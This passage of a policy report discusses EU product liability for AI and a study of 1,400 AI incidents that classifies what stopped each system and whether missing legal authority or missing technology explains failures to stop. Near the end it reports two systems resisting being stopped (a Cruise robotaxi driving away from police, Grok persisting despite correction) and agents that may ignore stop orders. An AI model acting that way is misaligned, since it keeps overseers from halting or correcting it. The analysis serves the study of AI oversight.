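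The rejected job applicants could not use the Directive, however, because it does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. That also rules out claims over an unfair credit score or a false welfare debt. The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, so a missed cancer or a robotaxi crash could qualify. A manufacturer might be liable if its agent wiped someone's family photos, but not if it wiped a business database, as Replit's did. The Directive also does not make deployers liable for how they use a product. Claims against them depend mainly on national law, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made some of those claims easier to prove.

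Claims against manufacturers are easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not. It can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that the injured person would otherwise have excessive difficulty proving one. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues that existing law is inadequate for AI agents and proposes three changes.

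The European approach could tempt a company to give up the ability to update its product so that it could argue that any later defect was outside its control. Customers would then have software that nobody could repair. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act should limit this temptation from December 2027, when it will require manufacturers of most connected products to fix security flaws for a set period after sale. Because the Act deals with security, it may not help when a secure AI system makes dangerous mistakes.

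## What 1,400 recorded incidents show about who stops AI systems

Companies, regulators and courts can stop an AI system even where no AI law requires them to. To find out how often they do, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. A non-profit compiles it, mostly from news articles. Perez asked what stopped each system and, if nothing did, what could have.

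### How the study worked

Perez used a copy of the database from May 2026, with 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400. Both models read the same reports, but neither saw the other's answers. AI was incidental to the harm in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

Perez settled some of the models' disagreements personally and others by applying six rules. For the rest, Perez defaulted to the answer less favourable to the study's argument. The coding rules were set before either model began, but Perez registered the method for settling disagreements only after both had finished and after looking at how they differed on 200 incidents. Perez registered it before the overall results, but this is still less strict than fixing everything in advance.

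Only an interruption of the system or its use counted as a stop. Apologies, lawsuits, later software fixes and withdrawing a system after the harm was over did not count.

### What stopped the systems

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| The company or other organisation responsible withdrew it | 76 | 32% |
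| A government agency ordered a halt | 58 | 24% |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical mechanism inside the system halted it | 32 | 13% |

The last row, which comes closest to the popular idea of a kill switch, has the fewest incidents. But the database is especially likely to miss stops of this kind. When a trading firm's automatic limit blocks a mistaken order, nobody is harmed and no newspaper reports it. Adding just 731 unrecorded stops to the count would make stops as common as failures to stop. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that many harms go unrecorded too. The 80% figure therefore describes the incidents in the database, not AI systems in general.

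The database also misses most systems that organisations drop before anyone uses them. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, found that organisations often abandon AI projects for reasons unrelated to ethics, such as a lack of good data, high costs or a change of priorities.

The best-known halt in the study is the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. Automatic flight-control software called MCAS had contributed to two fatal crashes, the second in March 2019. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March, before investigators had established the cause. The FAA's order took effect immediately, except that aircraft already in the air could finish their flights.

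The FAA did not set a date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again, including new software, and the new training pilots needed. Perez finds no equivalent in AI law to this sequence of halt, repair, checking and conditional return. The sequence is a good model for restarting a dangerous system, but the FAA stopped this one too late, since it did not ground the aircraft after the first crash. The study records only whether a stop happened, so it gives this one the same weight as a halt that prevents all harm.

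The rule about late withdrawals also produces odd results. In 2016 a security robot patrolling a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a 16-month-old boy, who suffered a scrape and minor bruising. The robot resumed its patrol once the way was clear, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez did not count the withdrawal as a stop because the harm was over, yet the study counts Uber's decision to suspend testing after the fatal crash in Tempe. Both decisions came too late for the person who was hurt but could have protected others. If the 972 include many cases like the mall's, the study understates how often organisations react to harm, but not how often they react in time to prevent it.

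Some kind of response is common. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, classified the responses in 6,893 entries from three incident databases. Between 77% and 81% of these entries mentioned a corrective or restrictive step, legal or regulatory action, a financial measure, or avoidance and denial. A company can face a lawsuit or deny responsibility while its system keeps running, so these figures do not contradict Perez. Popchanovska and colleagues also warn that a reported response may never have happened.

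Official explanations from the companies involved are much rarer. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents from the database Perez used. Editors had tagged responses to 48 of them, but most of the tagged reports described what victims, legislators or other people did, or quoted a company answering a journalist. The few companies that issued their own responses, including the one behind the mall robot, promised to improve but did not explain what they had learned. A response was no more likely when the responsible company was easy to identify.

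### When authority was missing, and when technology was

The two models classified the 972 incidents without a stop by whether one had been feasible. In 340 of them, someone could have stopped the system by pressing a switch or using a legal power, but nobody did. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the necessary legal or institutional authority (506 cases, or 80%) or technology (126 cases) was missing. The study classed no incident as impossible to stop.

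Perez concludes that, for most harms, stopping AI is more a legal problem than a technical one. Experts at the 2025 Athens Roundtable reached a similar view. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes the means of enforcement as "largely absent" and the capacity to respond as existing only on paper.

"Missing authority" usually means that no outsider has the power to make a company switch off its system, though the company itself can normally do so. Perez's main example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. American courts used its scores for years in decisions on bail and sentencing, even after the news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in them in 2016. Perez argues that no institution had the job of reviewing, suspending or withdrawing the software.

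That is a fair criticism, but COMPAS is an awkward example of missing authority. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court could have barred the scores from sentencing in the state, but it allowed judges to keep using them. One could equally say that the court had the authority to stop their use and chose not to. But nobody had a continuing duty to check whether the scores were accurate enough to keep.

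This distinction was similarly hard for the two models, which gave different answers in 273 of the 972 cases about whether a stop was available or merely possible. Typically, a company could have shut its system down but had no legal duty to. Where no other rule applied, Perez counted such cases as available, which reduced the number of cases with something missing.

Across all the feasibility questions, the models chose the same answer for 60% of incidents. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80%, but chance could account for much of that agreement. Two coders who each answered "nothing" at random four times in five would agree on about 65% of incidents. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.46 on what stopped the system and 0.32 on feasibility.

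Matching classifications can also be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 difficult or high-stakes cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. The finding that most systems kept running is still fairly secure, because 83% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically involved no stop. The reasons nothing stopped them are much less certain.

Existing laws may also give regulators more power than the models identified. Richards and colleagues looked at seven incidents with tagged responses in which one company had both developed and run a system that harmed its users. Authorities held the company to account in three of them, sometimes under ordinary trading or data laws. Seven incidents are too few to show how often this happens, but a coder relying on news reports could easily overlook such laws.

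### The pattern reverses for physical harm and agents

What was missing depended strongly on the kind of harm and on how independently the system acted.

| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **Kind of system** | | | |
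| Not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The mall robot illustrates the technical gap. The mall was free to remove it, but the robot lacked the hazard detection that would have stopped it before it hit the child. A court order would not have stopped it in time. Someone denied a loan by biased software has the opposite problem, because the software is easy to switch off but it is hard to make the lender do it.

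Perez did not plan this comparison, and the labels for harm and independence were the least reliable in the study. The physical row also includes 18 chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or dangerous medical advice. A chatbot can technically end a conversation, but reliably recognising when it should is harder. Counting these 18 as missing authority would split the physical harms almost evenly, with 31 missing authority and 33 missing technology. Leaving them out preserves the pattern, at 13 to 33.

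Most of the recorded harm came from fairly simple systems. Of the 1,213 incidents, 883 involved neither an agent nor a tool that assisted a human decision. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* also finds that many harms came from single-purpose systems, and criticises policies that use computing power to predict which systems are dangerous. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, with its $100 million threshold for computing power, would almost certainly not have covered COMPAS or the mall robot.

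### How much depends on deepfakes

The overall split between missing authority and missing technology depends heavily on a rule for coding harm from deepfakes and other AI-generated content on online platforms. The rule counts this harm as a gap in authority, because a legal duty to remove the material could stop it from spreading. But Perez also accepts that platforms cannot reliably detect such material before anyone sees it, which would make the harm a gap in technology.

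In the published figures, the rule settled a disagreement between the models in 78 of the 506 authority cases. One model's explanations cite the rule in 331 cases and the other's in 322. Both cite it in 249 cases, so at least one cites it in 404.

| Treatment of the deepfake cases | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 506 | 126 | 80% |
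| Count the 78 as technical | 428 | 204 | 68% |
| Count the 249 as technical | 257 | 375 | 41% |
| Leave out the 249 | 257 | 126 | 67% |
| Leave out the 404 | 102 | 126 | 45% |

Perez reports the result in the second row, but the last three rows go further and considerably weaken the study's main legal finding. Reclassifying 191 cases would reverse it. Excluding the deepfakes avoids deciding what they lacked, and the results then range from twice as many cases of missing authority as missing technology to slightly more cases of missing technology. The counts of 249 and 404 are approximate because they come from a keyword search of the models' explanations.

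A case from Westfield, New Jersey, shows why the classification is difficult. In 2023 high-school students reportedly shared fake nude images of their classmates in private group chats. The police investigated but could not recover any of them. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 now requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The law creates authority that was missing before and could limit the damage in many cases. But a victim in Westfield would have struggled to identify images that the police could not find, and a whole school could see them within 48 hours.

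When the developer and deployer are both unknown, the platform may be the only organisation that a court or regulator can reach. According to Richards and colleagues, neither was known in 9.4% of incidents, and four-fifths of those involved deepfakes.

### The few cases involving agents

Perez classed only 120 incidents as involving agents, and the category includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots as well as software. Of the 30 agent cases that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. Six cases are weak evidence about software agents, though Summer Yue's inability to halt her email agent from her phone is consistent with them.

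Agents were nevertheless stopped more often, in 32% of their incidents, compared with 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 18% for the rest. Perez does not know why. One likely reason is that many of these agents are vehicles, which need permits that a regulator can suspend. A regulator can take a whole fleet off the road after a crash, even if nobody could have stopped the car in the seconds before it.

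Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither incident clearly shows a system working out how to avoid being stopped. The count excludes the attack on Hugging Face, which happened after Perez's copy of the database was made.

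The database also added Yue's case after that copy was made. Atherton (2026) lists it in *AI Incident Roundup* among 148 entries added between May and July, 11 of which are grouped under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. These numbers partly reflect which subjects the editors chose to research, so they cannot show whether such incidents are becoming more common.

Larger collections of agent incidents now exist. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 incidents in which something went wrong between an agent and the people using or encountering it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and Birur, 2026) catalogues 487 events, including 92 safety failures that involved no attacker. Kumar and colleagues caution that their registry cannot show how often agents fail or how well controls work. But researchers could use both collections to investigate Perez's questions,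 with far more than six software agents to study.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public reports leave out sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history. Without them, a researcher may be unable to tell whether an agent ignored an order to stop, never received it, or lost it while condensing its instructions. Each fault needs a different fix. The incident-reporting laws in California, New York and the EU will not give outside researchers these records, because none provides for publishing the individual reports.
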